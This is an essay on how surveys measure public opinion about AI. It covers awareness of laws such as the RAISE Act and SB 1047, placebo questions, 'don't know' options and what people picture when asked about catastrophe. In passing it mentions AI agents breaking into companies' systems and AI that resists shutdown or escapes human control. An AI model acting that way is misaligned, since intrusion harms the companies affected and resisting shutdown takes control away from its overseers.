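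Most Germans had still not heard of the regulation after the EU adopted it as the AI Act. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports another Forsa survey, of 1,001 people, for the TÜV Association, which represents German technical inspection companies. The survey also found that 68% had little or no confidence that government policy would limit the harms of AI. The Decoder interprets this as general distrust of politics, since so few people knew what the policy was. ChatGPT is better known than the law. CEDMO's *ChatGPT is Widely Known Across Europe* found that about 80% of people across nine countries were familiar with it by the end of 2025, with Germany among the highest.

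Most people don't follow policy closely in other fields either. In November 2025, a week after President Trump announced a 28-point plan to end the war between Russia and Ukraine, YouGov (2025) asked 1,628 American adult citizens how much they knew about it. Only 8% said "a lot" and 22% said "some". The following June, after the US government and Anthropic had disagreed about an AI model, Verasight asked people which of the two they trusted more to judge whether a model was safe. A majority (56%) said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The public seems to pay about as little attention to a dispute over AI as to a peace plan for a major war.

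Evidence on what people know about American AI laws is weaker, because pollsters have tended to describe a measure and ask for a view without first checking whether people knew about it. In December 2025, Tech Oversight Project asked about federal pre-emption, or stopping the states from making their own AI laws. It began the question with "As you may know" and told people that Trump had signed an order to restrict state laws. Then 57% said states should be able to pass AI laws, 24% said they shouldn't and 18% weren't sure. The poll didn't measure how many already knew about the order.

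People can be undecided about a policy they follow closely or take a side on one they have just heard of, so the share who are unsure doesn't show how many are unaware. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* reports that 32% of Trump voters were unsure about pre-emption. They may have been unsure only because their party's leaders favoured an idea they disliked.

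Polls on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, got opposite results when the questions supplied nearly all the information. In July, AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) said the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken precautions, and gave arguments from both sides. It found 59% in favour and 20% against. A month later, Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, told 1,005 likely voters that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars for not obeying "state bureaucrats". He found 28% in favour and 46% against.

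Opinion may have moved a little in that month, and the samples weren't identical, but the obvious reason for the 31-point drop in support is that the polls described the bill differently. Someone who already knew the bill could have recognised Rosenblatt's description as an opponent's and discounted it. Rosenblatt asked how much people had heard about AI, and 42% said "a lot", but he didn't ask whether they had heard of SB 1047. In September, Economic Security Project (2024) gave 1,136 voters a friendlier description of the bill and then asked for their view "based on what you've heard about this bill". Many of them must have heard nothing about it beyond the four sentences they had just been given.

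New York's RAISE Act would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to test them for catastrophic risks before release. Shelter (2025), in *NEW POLL*, an article that his polling company paid to publish, reports that 84% of 1,002 registered voters in the state supported the act in May 2025 and 8% opposed it. He doesn't report how many had heard of it. It's hard to believe that the 92% who took a side had all followed a technical bill closely. In Siena Research Institute's *Strong majorities of Democrats, NYC voters support Gov, Leg giving NYC ability* (2026), 61% of New York voters had never heard of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican running for governor, or had no opinion about him. But voters can judge an unfamiliar bill if a pollster explains it in two sentences, which they can't do with only a candidate's name. The 84% is best understood as support for testing dangerous systems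 before release, from people who mostly learned during the interview that a bill would require it.

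## Whether people answer when they have no opinion

Many of the voters who judged the RAISE Act had probably never heard of it. Placebo questions, which ask about something invented, can show how readily people answer questions about things they have never heard of.

### Laws that don't exist

The most famous placebo result is also one of the least reliable. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill reported that 70% of people had given an opinion on the Metallic Metals Act, which he had made up. They chose from four statements, including that the act would be a good move for the United States and that it was of no value at all, with no "don't know" option. Gill didn't report in his article how many people he had asked or how hard the interviewers had pressed them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later looked for records of the survey, found none, and concluded that it was best treated as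 an anecdote.

Better experiments have produced lower figures. In the late 1970s Bishop and his colleagues asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, should be repealed. A third of respondents took a side, according to the University of Cincinnati's news item *Vanity Fair* (2019). Bishop called their answers pseudo-opinions and blamed social pressure, since few people like to admit to an interviewer that they have never heard of something.

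Schuman and Presser asked about real bills so obscure that hardly anyone could have known about them, such as the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978. Roughly three in ten people took a side when interviewers didn't mention the option of having no opinion, compared with about one in ten when they did.

These shares don't show how people chose their answers. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would also evaluate policies that didn't exist. They rejected the idea that these people were answering at random, and concluded that respondents work out what the question probably means and then answer according to their party loyalties and the political arguments of the day. For example, someone might take the Public Affairs Act for a spending programme and want to repeal it because she thinks the government spends too much.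 Her answer reflects a real view about spending, even though the act doesn't exist. This conclusion fits the account in which people assemble answers from whatever comes to mind much better than it fits Converse's account, in which they guess.

Earlier American research had found pseudo-opinions mostly among less educated people. In Britain, Sturgis and Smith found them more often among people who said they were interested in politics, especially when the question about interest came first. People who had just claimed to follow politics presumably found it awkward to admit that they didn't know about a policy. Political knowledge made pseudo-opinions less likely, but it had a weaker effect than interest. An AI poll that opens by asking people how much they have heard about AI could therefore encourage some of them to bluff on later questions.

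Questions about real people can produce similar answers. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 American adults in February and March whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump of regulating AI. Nobody can know, yet only 1% gave no answer. Among Democrats, 73% said she would have done better, and among Republicans, 68% said worse. On the economy, the figures were 84% and 81%. Most people were probably giving their general view of Harris and Trump, though 24% said she would have been about the same on AI, compared with 11% on the economy.

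### An invented technology company

Alvarez and colleagues asked voters whether they had heard of Moros, a technology company that doesn't exist, and 1.8% said they had. This is the closest thing to a placebo question in recent AI polling. Researchers can use this figure to correct the results for the real companies, since some people may have falsely claimed to have heard of those too.

Let k be the share of people who have really heard of a company, a the share who say they have, and f the share who claim to have heard of the invented one. If people who don't know the real company tick it as often as people tick Moros, then:

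a = k + (1 − k)f

Solving for k gives:

k = (a − f)/(1 − f)

For Anthropic, this is (0.47 − 0.018)/(1 − 0.018) = 0.46, so the correction lowers recognition from 47% to 46%. For xAI, it lowers recognition from 15% to 13%. The correction would be too small if "Anthropic" sounded more like a company people ought to know than "Moros" did. But even if 10% of those who had never heard of Anthropic ticked it anyway, recognition would still be 41%.

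The 1.8% rate is far below the third of people who judged the Public Affairs Act, but this doesn't mean people have stopped bluffing. Someone who doesn't know a company can leave its box on a checklist empty, while someone asked whether to repeal a law has to take a side or admit to having no view. Moros tests whether people report honestly which names they recognise. Voters may recognise Anthropic but have no opinion of it, or give a pollster an opinion without recognising the name.

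### A placebo test for AI laws

To find out how many people have a view of a particular AI law, a pollster could compare answers about it with answers about an invented one. Each respondent would see either New York's RAISE Act or a fictitious act with a similar name. Half would see only the name, and half would also read a short description saying that the act requires AI systems to be tested before release. The description would be the same for both acts. Half of the people in each of these four groups would also get an option such as "I don't know enough to say". With 4,000 respondents, each of the resulting eight groups would have 500 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 6 points.

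Suppose that 45% of people who see only the name take a side on the real act and 30% do so on the invented one. The formula used for Moros then gives (0.45 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.21, so about a fifth of people have a view of the real act. If the two acts get equal support among people who read the description, results like the 84% for the RAISE Act measure support for testing AI systems in general.

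A pollster would need to choose the names carefully. People can infer almost nothing from "Public Affairs Act" or "SB 1047", but a title with "AI safety" in it gives them a good idea of what they are judging. The pollster could try both kinds.

It would also help to show some people an invented act with the opposite aim, such as one that stops states from requiring safety tests. People with a general view about regulation should support one act and oppose the other, while people who say yes to everything would support both. If answers to the invented acts were unrelated to people's views on government and business, that would favor Converse's explanation over Sturgis and Smith's. The pollster should tell respondents at the end which act was fictitious.

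### Offering people a way out

Most pollsters don't ask placebo questions, but they can offer a no-opinion option. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) measured the effect of offering one online. They asked 4,810 Americans on Prolific whether they supported or opposed eight policies, including a minimum wage, vaccine mandates and the estate tax. A random half saw "don't know" below the two answers. Both halves could skip any question.

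People without a "don't know" option skipped a question 10 times out of 19,240 (0.05%). People with the option chose it or skipped the question 15% of the time. They chose "don't know" 38.5% of the time on the estate tax and 20% on capital gains tax, compared with roughly 6 to 13% on the other six policies.

Later in the survey, Elkjær and Wlezien repeated three of the questions and switched which half of the respondents could answer "don't know". One respondent, who had said "don't know" about the estate tax and now had to take a side, wrote to them that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

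A tiny share of missing answers in an online poll is poor evidence that everyone has an opinion. For instance, the Program for Public Consultation (2026) at the University of Maryland asked a national online sample about a proposal on AI weapons that can fire without a direct human command. It found 79% in favour, 21% against, and 1% who refused or didn't know.

Adding the "don't know" option lowered average support for the policies from 67.3% to 58.8% of everyone asked, and three of the eight lost majority support. But among people who took a side, the balance shifted by only about 1 point on average and 3 points at most. People who would have said "don't know" must therefore have split much like everyone else when they had to choose. Leaving out the option mostly exaggerates how many people are on each side and has less effect on which side is ahead.

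This wasn't true of the least informed respondents, the 18% who answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly. Among those who took a side, the option raised support by about 7 points on abortion and 6 points on an infrastructure bill. Without the option, they were almost evenly split on the estate tax, but with it, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. The best-informed respondents hardly changed on any of these questions. On three other policies, including vaccine mandates, the least informed didn't shift in the expected direction.

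Elkjær and Wlezien attribute the shifts mainly to random guessing, which pulls results towards 50%. For the estate tax, guessing explains only part of the shift. If half the least informed people had no view and answered at random, support for keeping the tax would have risen from 39% to about 45%, only around half the observed change. The rest could be chance, or some people may have preferred to keep a tax they didn't understand.

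People who gave an opinion when offered a "don't know" option were also more confident in their answers than people who weren't offered one, and the difference was largest on the estate tax. But confidence was high on every issue. Even on the estate tax, about 79% of people who gave an opinion said they were fairly or extremely sure of it.

AI polls probably include some questions on which most people have opinions and others on which many don't. Most people can say whether AI worries them about as easily as they can judge the minimum wage. Questions about who should license frontier models, and on what terms, are harder for them to answer, like questions about the estate tax.

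### The case against a no-opinion option

Many survey organisations deliberately leave out a "no opinion" option. They rely mainly on Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), who analysed nine experiments in three household surveys in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*. Krosnick and colleagues argue that people who do have views also choose the option to avoid the effort of working out an answer, a form of satisficing. As this predicts, more people chose it later in the questionnaire, and it attracted people who were putting in little effort. It was also most popular among the least educated.

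If a no-opinion option mainly removed people with no opinion, the remaining answers should be of better quality. Suppose a fifth of respondents are guessing on an evenly split question, and the other respondents' answers correlate at 0.60 between two interviews. The correlation for the whole sample would be 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48, and removing the guessers would raise it to 0.60. Krosnick and colleagues compared surveys with and without the option, checking whether answers were consistent over time and whether they responded to a change in the question. Answers were no worse on either measure when surveys left the option out, which suggests that it had removed some meaningful opinions as well as guesses.

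This is a serious objection, but it's weaker for online polls. The surveys dated from around 1990 and used interviewers, who can record "don't know" when someone volunteers it. Online respondents have no interviewer to tell, and Elkjær and Wlezien found that they almost never skip questions.

People chose the no-opinion option more often when they answered secretly than when they answered aloud, but the reason is ambiguous. They may have made less effort because nobody was watching, which would fit the satisficing theory. Or they may have felt less need to pretend to have a view, in which case the secret answers were more honest.

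Some people choose "don't know" to hide an opinion. Elkjær and Wlezien cite research by the political scientist Adam Berinsky, who found this in answers to questions about racial integration. This is probably less of a problem for questions about AI risk, since few people would be ashamed to say whether they are worried about AI.

A pollster could accommodate both sides by offering a no-opinion option and then asking anyone who chose it which way they lean. The pollster could then report separately how many people gave a view at first, how many gave only a leaning when asked, and how many still gave neither.

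### Who withholds an opinion about AI

*A Bourdieusian theory on communicating an opinion about AI governance* (Binst, Bircan and Smets, 2025) examines who gave no-opinion answers in Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. It uses four questions about AI governance from a 2019 survey of 27,382 people and two from a later one about AI's effects on jobs and daily life. People in higher social positions were more likely to give an opinion. Whether people gave one also varied with the social class they placed themselves in, whether they felt able to understand politics and science, and whether they thought politicians took notice of people like them.

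Binst and colleagues explain this with a theory by the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. People with education and status learn that others expect them to have opinions and will listen to them, so they get into the habit of forming some. People with little influence have less reason to form opinions, and may find that researchers have written the questions in language they don't use. On this theory, people may answer "don't know" because they lack confidence, as well as because they have no view. Confident people can be wrong too. In the British placebo results, people who said they were interested in politics were more willing to judge a policy that didn't exist.

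Many analysts exclude respondents who didn't answer. Binst and colleagues mention one study of attitudes to AI whose sample fell from 27,901 to 16,672, a loss of 40%. If those excluded are mostly of one kind, this changes whose opinion the study reports. Suppose graduates are 30% of the population, and 90% of them answer a question about AI regulation, compared with 60% of everyone else. Graduates will then supply 39% of the opinions (27 out of 69). Allowing "don't know" can therefore give educated people too much weight, but without that option some of the answers from everyone else will be guesses. Publishing the share of "don't know" answers for each group would at least show how large the problem is.

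### The same respondents with different options

Two AI surveys from 2026 show that the share of people without an opinion can vary widely between questions in the same questionnaire. In one of them, conducted by Verasight in June, 85% of respondents were concerned about AI systems that humans can't control or shut down (46% very, 39% somewhat). The other 15% were not at all concerned, and no "not sure" answer was listed. When the same people were asked whether the government or Anthropic should judge a model's safety, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to choose.

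The second question let people decline to give an opinion, but it was also harder, because it concerned a particular dispute that many people hadn't followed. The answers therefore don't show that half of the 85% who were concerned had no real view.

Verasight also asked more generally who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety. In response, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% weren't sure. Both questions had a no-opinion option, but the share choosing it was 21 percentage points lower on the general one. Nearly all of that difference went to the government, which got 49% instead of 30%, while the companies' share was almost the same as Anthropic's 14%. Many people who hadn't followed the dispute apparently still thought that governments should overrule companies. The wording may have contributed, because "not familiar enough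 with the situation" is a more comfortable excuse than "not sure".

Elkjær and Wlezien's results give a rough idea of how much a no-opinion option could have reduced the 85% who said they were concerned. At the average rate they found, 15% of the sample would have chosen it. If all of those people had otherwise said they were concerned, 70% of the sample would still be concerned, or 82% of those with a view. At the 38.5% rate they found for the estate tax question, the figures would be 46.5% and 76%. Even on this harsh assumption, concern would still be the most common answer, though less than half of the public might give it.

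The result for the question about Anthropic is much less clear. Of the 44% who expressed a view, 68% trusted the government more (30/44), but that figure describes the whole public only if the other 56% would have split the same way. If Verasight had made the undecided choose, the government's share could have been anywhere from 30%, if they had all chosen Anthropic, to 86%, if they had all chosen the government. A bigger sample would not narrow this range, which is many times wider than the poll's margin of error of 2.8 points. The government would have had a majority if at least 36% of the undecided had chosen it (20/56).

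The range shows what could have happened if people had been forced to choose, not that they have a hidden preference. If the 56% really have no view, the full result is that most people have no opinion and the rest favour the government by about two to one. A headline saying that 68% of Americans trust the government over Anthropic would be wrong whether or not the 56% have a view.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a similar contrast in spring. Only 1% of respondents were unsure or refused to answer when asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, compared with 33% when asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. The center's tables combine "don't know", "not sure" and refusals, so they don't show whether both questions offered the same "don't know" or "not sure" options.

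The results suggest that the survey's AI questions didn't all offer the same way to give no opinion. The no-opinion share was 0 or 1% on several questions and at least 7% on all the others, a gap that would be odd if the options had been the same.

The share of people who were unsure also varied by subject. Annenberg used the same answer scale to ask about AI's likely impact in 13 areas, and the unsure share ranged from 7% for jobs and for education to 30% for competition with China. So the difference between 1% and 33% probably reflects both the answer options and the difficulty of the questions.

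The third of people who were unsure matter less to the result on who should lead. The federal government had 52% and the states 15%, so even if everyone who was unsure had chosen the states, the federal government would still have been ahead by 52% to 48%. Allowing for sampling error, that worst case is too close to call, but it's very unlikely. In Verasight's result on Anthropic, the people without an opinion outnumber everyone else, so their answers could reverse it.

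### Neutral answers that mean "don't know"

A neutral midpoint, such as "neither support nor oppose", is meant for people who have considered a question and settled on a middle position. But someone who has never thought about a policy can also truthfully say that she neither supports nor opposes it.

*Middle alternatives revisited* reports a test of whether people who choose the midpoint hold a middle opinion or none. In April and May 2008, Ipsos MORI interviewers asked each of 3,113 people in Britain one of three questions, about the European Commission's performance, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. They then asked everyone who had chosen "neither", the midpoint, whether they had an opinion in the middle or didn't really have one. When those who explained themselves in their own words are included, the midpoint meant "no opinion" for 79% of the people who chose it on the Commission,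 84% on nanotechnology and 69% on modified food.

On the Commission question, 29% of people said "don't know" and 30% chose the midpoint. If 79% of those who chose the midpoint had no opinion, then about 53% of all respondents had none, nearly twice the share who said "don't know".

People who hid their lack of an opinion in this way tended to be more interested in the subject than those who said "don't know" openly. That fits embarrassment better than laziness as a motive, and it matches the pattern for fictitious issues. When the interviewers offered a visible "don't know" option to a new sample that October, more people said "don't know" about the Commission, but just as many chose the midpoint as before.

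Annenberg's question about building new data centres in people's own area has such a midpoint. In spring 30% said "neither", and nobody was recorded as unsure. If the British rates applied, 21 to 25 of those 30 points would come from people with no opinion. The real number is probably lower, because the British researchers deliberately chose subjects that few people cared about, and people are more likely to have feelings about a nearby data centre than about nanotechnology.

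Midpoints that describe a definite position are less ambiguous. Someone who says the government has done "about the right amount" to regulate AI at least claims to approve of the current level. But Schuman and Presser suspected that people without a view sometimes choose these answers too, because they seem non-committal. In their experiments, offering such a midpoint reduced "don't know" answers by only about 2 points on average, which wasn't statistically significant.

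Verasight's question on uncontrollable AI had no neutral answer. "Somewhat concerned" was the middle of the three options, so it was the natural choice for someone who had no view and didn't want to seem alarmed or careless. Unlike "neither", it counts towards the total for concern. If half of the 39% who chose it had no opinion, about 66% of the sample would really be concerned, or 81% of those with a view. A follow-up question like the British one, put to everyone who says "somewhat concerned", would show whether half is about right.

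## What respondents picture when asked about AI catastrophe

Two people can both tell a pollster that they are "somewhat concerned" about AI and human survival while picturing different things. One might imagine a terrorist using a chatbot to help make a virus, and the other an army of robots that has stopped taking orders. Pollsters would count their answers as the same, even though they are about different risks.

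### How researchers find out what people had in mind

The standard method is the cognitive interview, in which a researcher asks someone a survey question and then asks how they understood it and reached their answer. *Cognitive Interviewing*, a guide from the CDC, the American public health agency, suggests follow-up questions (probes) such as "What do you think this term means?" A typical study has 20 to 50 participants, whom researchers choose for their experience rather than at random, so these interviews can reveal a misunderstanding but can't show how common it is.

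In late 2025 the polling company Gallup tested questions about AI with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) reports that people generally took "AI" to mean chatbots and often left out search tools and smart home devices. One South African called ChatGPT the fifteenth employee in his company. He also worried about jobs and said "This thing is gonna kill us". His reason was that it knows how people think and has their personal information, which a poll would not have recorded if he had only ticked "very concerned".

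Many participants who had never used AI still gave reasoned answers. This is weak evidence against the view that non-users have no opinion, though Gallup has not yet drawn firm conclusions.

*Evaluating survey questions* points out that the method assumes people can describe their own thinking without much distortion. They may instead invent a reason afterwards, which was also a problem for Zaller and Feldman's experiment.

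Researchers have begun using chatbots to interview far more people. In *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, Hinck, King and colleagues (2026) interviewed people this way about some of the most common survey questions and found large gaps between what researchers meant and what respondents understood. However, *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) reports that AI interviewers can draw out more specific and detailed answers, but not consistently, and that one type of follow-up question made slightly more people quit the survey.

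### What "AI" brings to mind

In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center also asked people which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, and let them answer in their own words. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and 7% mentioned images and videos. The categories Pew reports add up to 61%, so many people must have given rarer answers or none.

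The 8% doesn't show how many people think of killer robots when a pollster asks about human extinction. Someone who normally associates AI with homework might think of *The Terminator* when asked about extinction, because no chatbot she has used seems capable of causing it.

What people picture may not affect their answers to a broad enough question. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked whether "AI", "robots" or both require careful management, varying the wording at random. About 82% agreed overall, and the wording made no detectable difference. With roughly 670 people per version, the experiment could have missed a difference of about 4 points. It also took place before ChatGPT existed, when fewer people had an everyday example of AI to contrast with robots.

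Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* found much larger differences on another question. In October 2025 the firm asked 500 American adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had in mind. Most had considered only how AI affects individuals, for example by saving them time. The other 36% had also considered its effects on society, such as job losses and surveillance.

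| What people considered | Benefits outweigh drawbacks | Drawbacks outweigh benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| Effects on society as well | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about, but the study can't show that. People chose what to think about, and the interviewer asked about it only after they had answered. Someone who already disliked AI may have brought up job losses to justify her answer. To test the firm's claim, a researcher would have to tell a random half of the sample to think about society before answering.

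The study is also small, and the firm that ran it sells this kind of interview. Only about 180 people considered society, so the 8-point lead for drawbacks among them has a margin of error of about 12 points. The difference between 62% and 31% is too large to be chance, so the two groups disagree, whatever the reason.

### Which dangers people name

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 57% of whom rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. The main reason this group wrote down most often was that AI would weaken human abilities and connections (27%), followed by damage to accurate information (18%), concerns about people's ability to control AI (17%) and misuse, including crime (11%).

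The 17% who mentioned control are about 10% of all adults, and some of them may not have been thinking of machines that act on their own. Pew illustrates the category with a man who wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI, which is a worry about government as much as about the technology.

Asking people what worries them most hides their other worries. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that over 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their greatest worry, and existential threats were not the main theme. Yet in a different survey of AI researchers, half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5% or more. A researcher can believe that and still worry more about something more likely or more immediate.

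Lists have the opposite problem, because they bring up dangers people might not have thought of. Anthropic (2026) gave 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms, and 64% were worried about job loss, 56% about becoming dependent on AI for thinking, and 52% about misinformation. People were more worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI, though YouGov did the fieldwork. This ordering also agrees with Quinnipiac's finding that more people fear humans using AI to do harm than fear AI agents doing harm on their own.

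*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, suggests a different emphasis. It compared the fears of 330 Americans with interviews given by 100 people whom *Time* magazine had named as influential in AI. The public feared AI getting out of control, while the influential people stressed regulation. But the man in Pew's survey feared loss of control because he expected regulation to fail, so the contrast may be smaller than it sounds.

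People who say they aren't worried can also mean different things. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the written comments of the 342 people who disagreed:

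- 36% said other problems were more important, often climate change.
- 23.4% said AI wouldn't cause extinction.
- 21.6% said AI wasn't a threat yet.
- 8.8% said AI would stay under human control.
- 2.9% dismissed the fear as science fiction.

Many of these people objected to comparing AI with nuclear war, not to taking action on AI. One rejected the idea that AI posed a risk of extinction but wanted it "carefully used and monitored". Others thought AI could do only what people had programmed it to do, a misconception similar to one that may have lowered scores on Battiston and colleagues' quiz. Those who said "not yet", including one who couldn't get Siri to take dictation, were judging the AI of 2023, and some may well answer differently now. Rethink Priorities warns that the comments may be rationalisations.

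### Extinction and loss of control

Specialists use these terms loosely too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that even people who write at length about losing control of AI rarely explain what control is or what humanity would lose. It points out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A bank that can't stop a faulty trading program for an hour has lost control of the program, but managers still run the bank. A respondent who worries about "loss of control" could mean an accident of this kind or the end of human rule.

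Pollsters often combine "extinction", which sounds more definite than "catastrophe", with other outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who expects machines to take over but keep humans alive could therefore give a high probability. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculates that the middle 90% of 1,321 of these answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Much of that spread must be real disagreement about the future, but some of it may come from different ideas of disempowerment.

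The public's answers can look contradictory for a similar reason. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023, 47.9% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, while 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. If the same people judged both statements, at least 5% agreed with both. Some may have agreed with whatever they read. But the two beliefs are compatible for someone who expects people to kill everyone using AI that they fully control.

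Naming AI may raise concern. When YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, 41% were very or somewhat concerned. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as concern about AI. Yet 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. "Threaten" is weaker than "end", and the polls used different samples, so naming AI may explain only part of the gap.

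Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea. In a 2023 poll, YouGov tried to avoid pushing people towards that idea by asking about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. It then asked people how concerned they were, except those who had said it was impossible for AI to end the human race.

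### What people mean by "2%" or "likely"

Asking for a number doesn't remove the ambiguity. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who studies forecasting, describes asking several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. His team then showed the same people the known odds of eight or ten events, including very rare ones, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

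These people had seen examples of very small probabilities, which few of us use in daily life, but had learned nothing new about AI. Yet 1 in 30 million may not be what they believe either. When the team removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thinks they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

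People with opposite outlooks on AI can give the same probability of extinction. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. In a survey of Americans by Rethink Priorities (2024), the median answer was also about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Reporting only the median would hide how many people think extinction is very unlikely.

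Words such as "likely" are no more precise. The Future of Life Institute defines "likely" as a chance of at least 61% when it reports that two-thirds of adults think advanced AI is likely to do "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called human extinction from AI likely. Only 6% of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. Even among those who called extinction likely, more than nine in ten (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two.

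Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. That seems plausible, but some voters may also use "likely" to mean "quite possible", or expect extinction to happen long after they die.

"Somewhat worried" also covers a wide range. Anthropic used a five-point scale and counted everyone who chose "somewhat worried" or higher as worried, so the 64% it reported as worried about job loss includes everyone except those who chose the lowest point or gave no rating.

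### A steady worry about something else

A man who always takes "AI" to mean armed robots will misunderstand a question about AI in the same way every time, whereas Achen's model treats misunderstanding as an error that varies at random from one interview to the next. His answers will be steady, and averaging several questions won't correct the mistake, because he will make it on each of them. A question can therefore be highly reliable without measuring what the pollster intended.

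A respondent's fear of AI may come entirely from films and still be a real attitude, but it may not be about the risk that a policy addresses. If he fears armed robots, a law requiring labs to check whether their chatbots help people make biological weapons won't reassure him, and his poll answer is weak evidence that he wants such a law.

In Zaller and Feldman's terms, these pictures are considerations, and different questions will bring different ones to mind. Some respondents may have had no picture until the pollster called. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that a majority of Americans were concerned about AI's long-term effects on society, but only half had thought about those effects with any frequency. If interviewers asked people what they had been thinking of and many had nothing to say, that would support Converse's view. Detailed replies wouldn't refute it, though, because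 people can make up a scenario as easily as an opinion.

### Whether a reasonable fear needs a mechanism

Voters' fear of an AI catastrophe can be reasonable even if they can't explain how it would happen. Specialists also find it hard to give a convincing account, and Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues that wiping out humanity wouldn't be easy. But a beginner can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which move will beat her. People who live beside a chemical plant have good reason to worry if its engineers are worried or if it keeps having accidents, even if they know no chemistry. Similarly, many AI researchers think catastrophe is possible, and AI agents have already broken into real companies' systems.

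This is a good defence of people whose worry depends on such evidence, but a weaker one of people who would be just as frightened if every engineer were calm and nothing had ever gone wrong.

The defence also supports a general demand for caution better than it supports any particular policy. Kauk uses a common classification of four routes to catastrophe: malicious use, competitive pressure, failures inside organisations, and AI that escapes human control. Restricting access to a dangerous model could stop a terrorist, but it wouldn't slow an arms race between governments or help a lab shut down a system that resists. A voter who can't say which of these she fears can reasonably ask for safety standards, but a legislator can't learn from her answer what the standards should cover.

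## Whether opinions about AI hang together

We might expect people who fear an AI catastrophe to want strict rules for frontier labs, and people who expect AI mainly to cure diseases to want looser ones. Converse found little constraint of this kind between people's opinions on most issues. If the same is true of AI, we should find that many people's answers don't fit together in this way.

### Correlations, factors and networks

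The simplest measure of constraint is the correlation between answers to two questions. But 20 questions make 190 pairs, so researchers often use factor analysis to look for a few underlying leanings (factors) that could account for most of the correlations. A question's loading on a leaning is the correlation between answers to the question and that leaning. If a single leaning accounts for all of the correlation between two questions, that correlation is the product of their loadings.

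Suppose people say how much they agree with four statements about AI, two hopeful and two fearful. In the first two columns of the table, each hopeful statement has a loading of 0.7 on its leaning. Each fearful statement does too, unless hope and fear are opposite ends of the same leaning, in which case its loading is −0.7.

| Pair of statements | One leaning | Two separate leanings | No leaning |
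|---|---|---|---|
| "AI is exciting" and "AI will help people" | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| "AI is dangerous" and "AI might take control" | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Either hopeful statement and either fearful one | −0.49 | 0 | 0 |

In real data the bottom row often falls somewhere between −0.49 and 0, which means that hope and fear are separate but partly opposed.

Network models link survey answers directly to each other instead of explaining them by underlying attitudes. A link means that one answer helps to predict another even when the researcher knows all the other answers. If people who fear AI support licensing only because both views go with distrust of big companies, the network will link both views to distrust but not to each other.

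### Whether hope and fear are opposites

In 2020 Schepman and Rodway published the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, which has 12 favourable statements about AI and 8 unfavourable ones. They found that the two sets reflected separate attitudes, though their sample was small, at 100 people according to *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context*. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* reports that they advise researchers to score the two sets separately.

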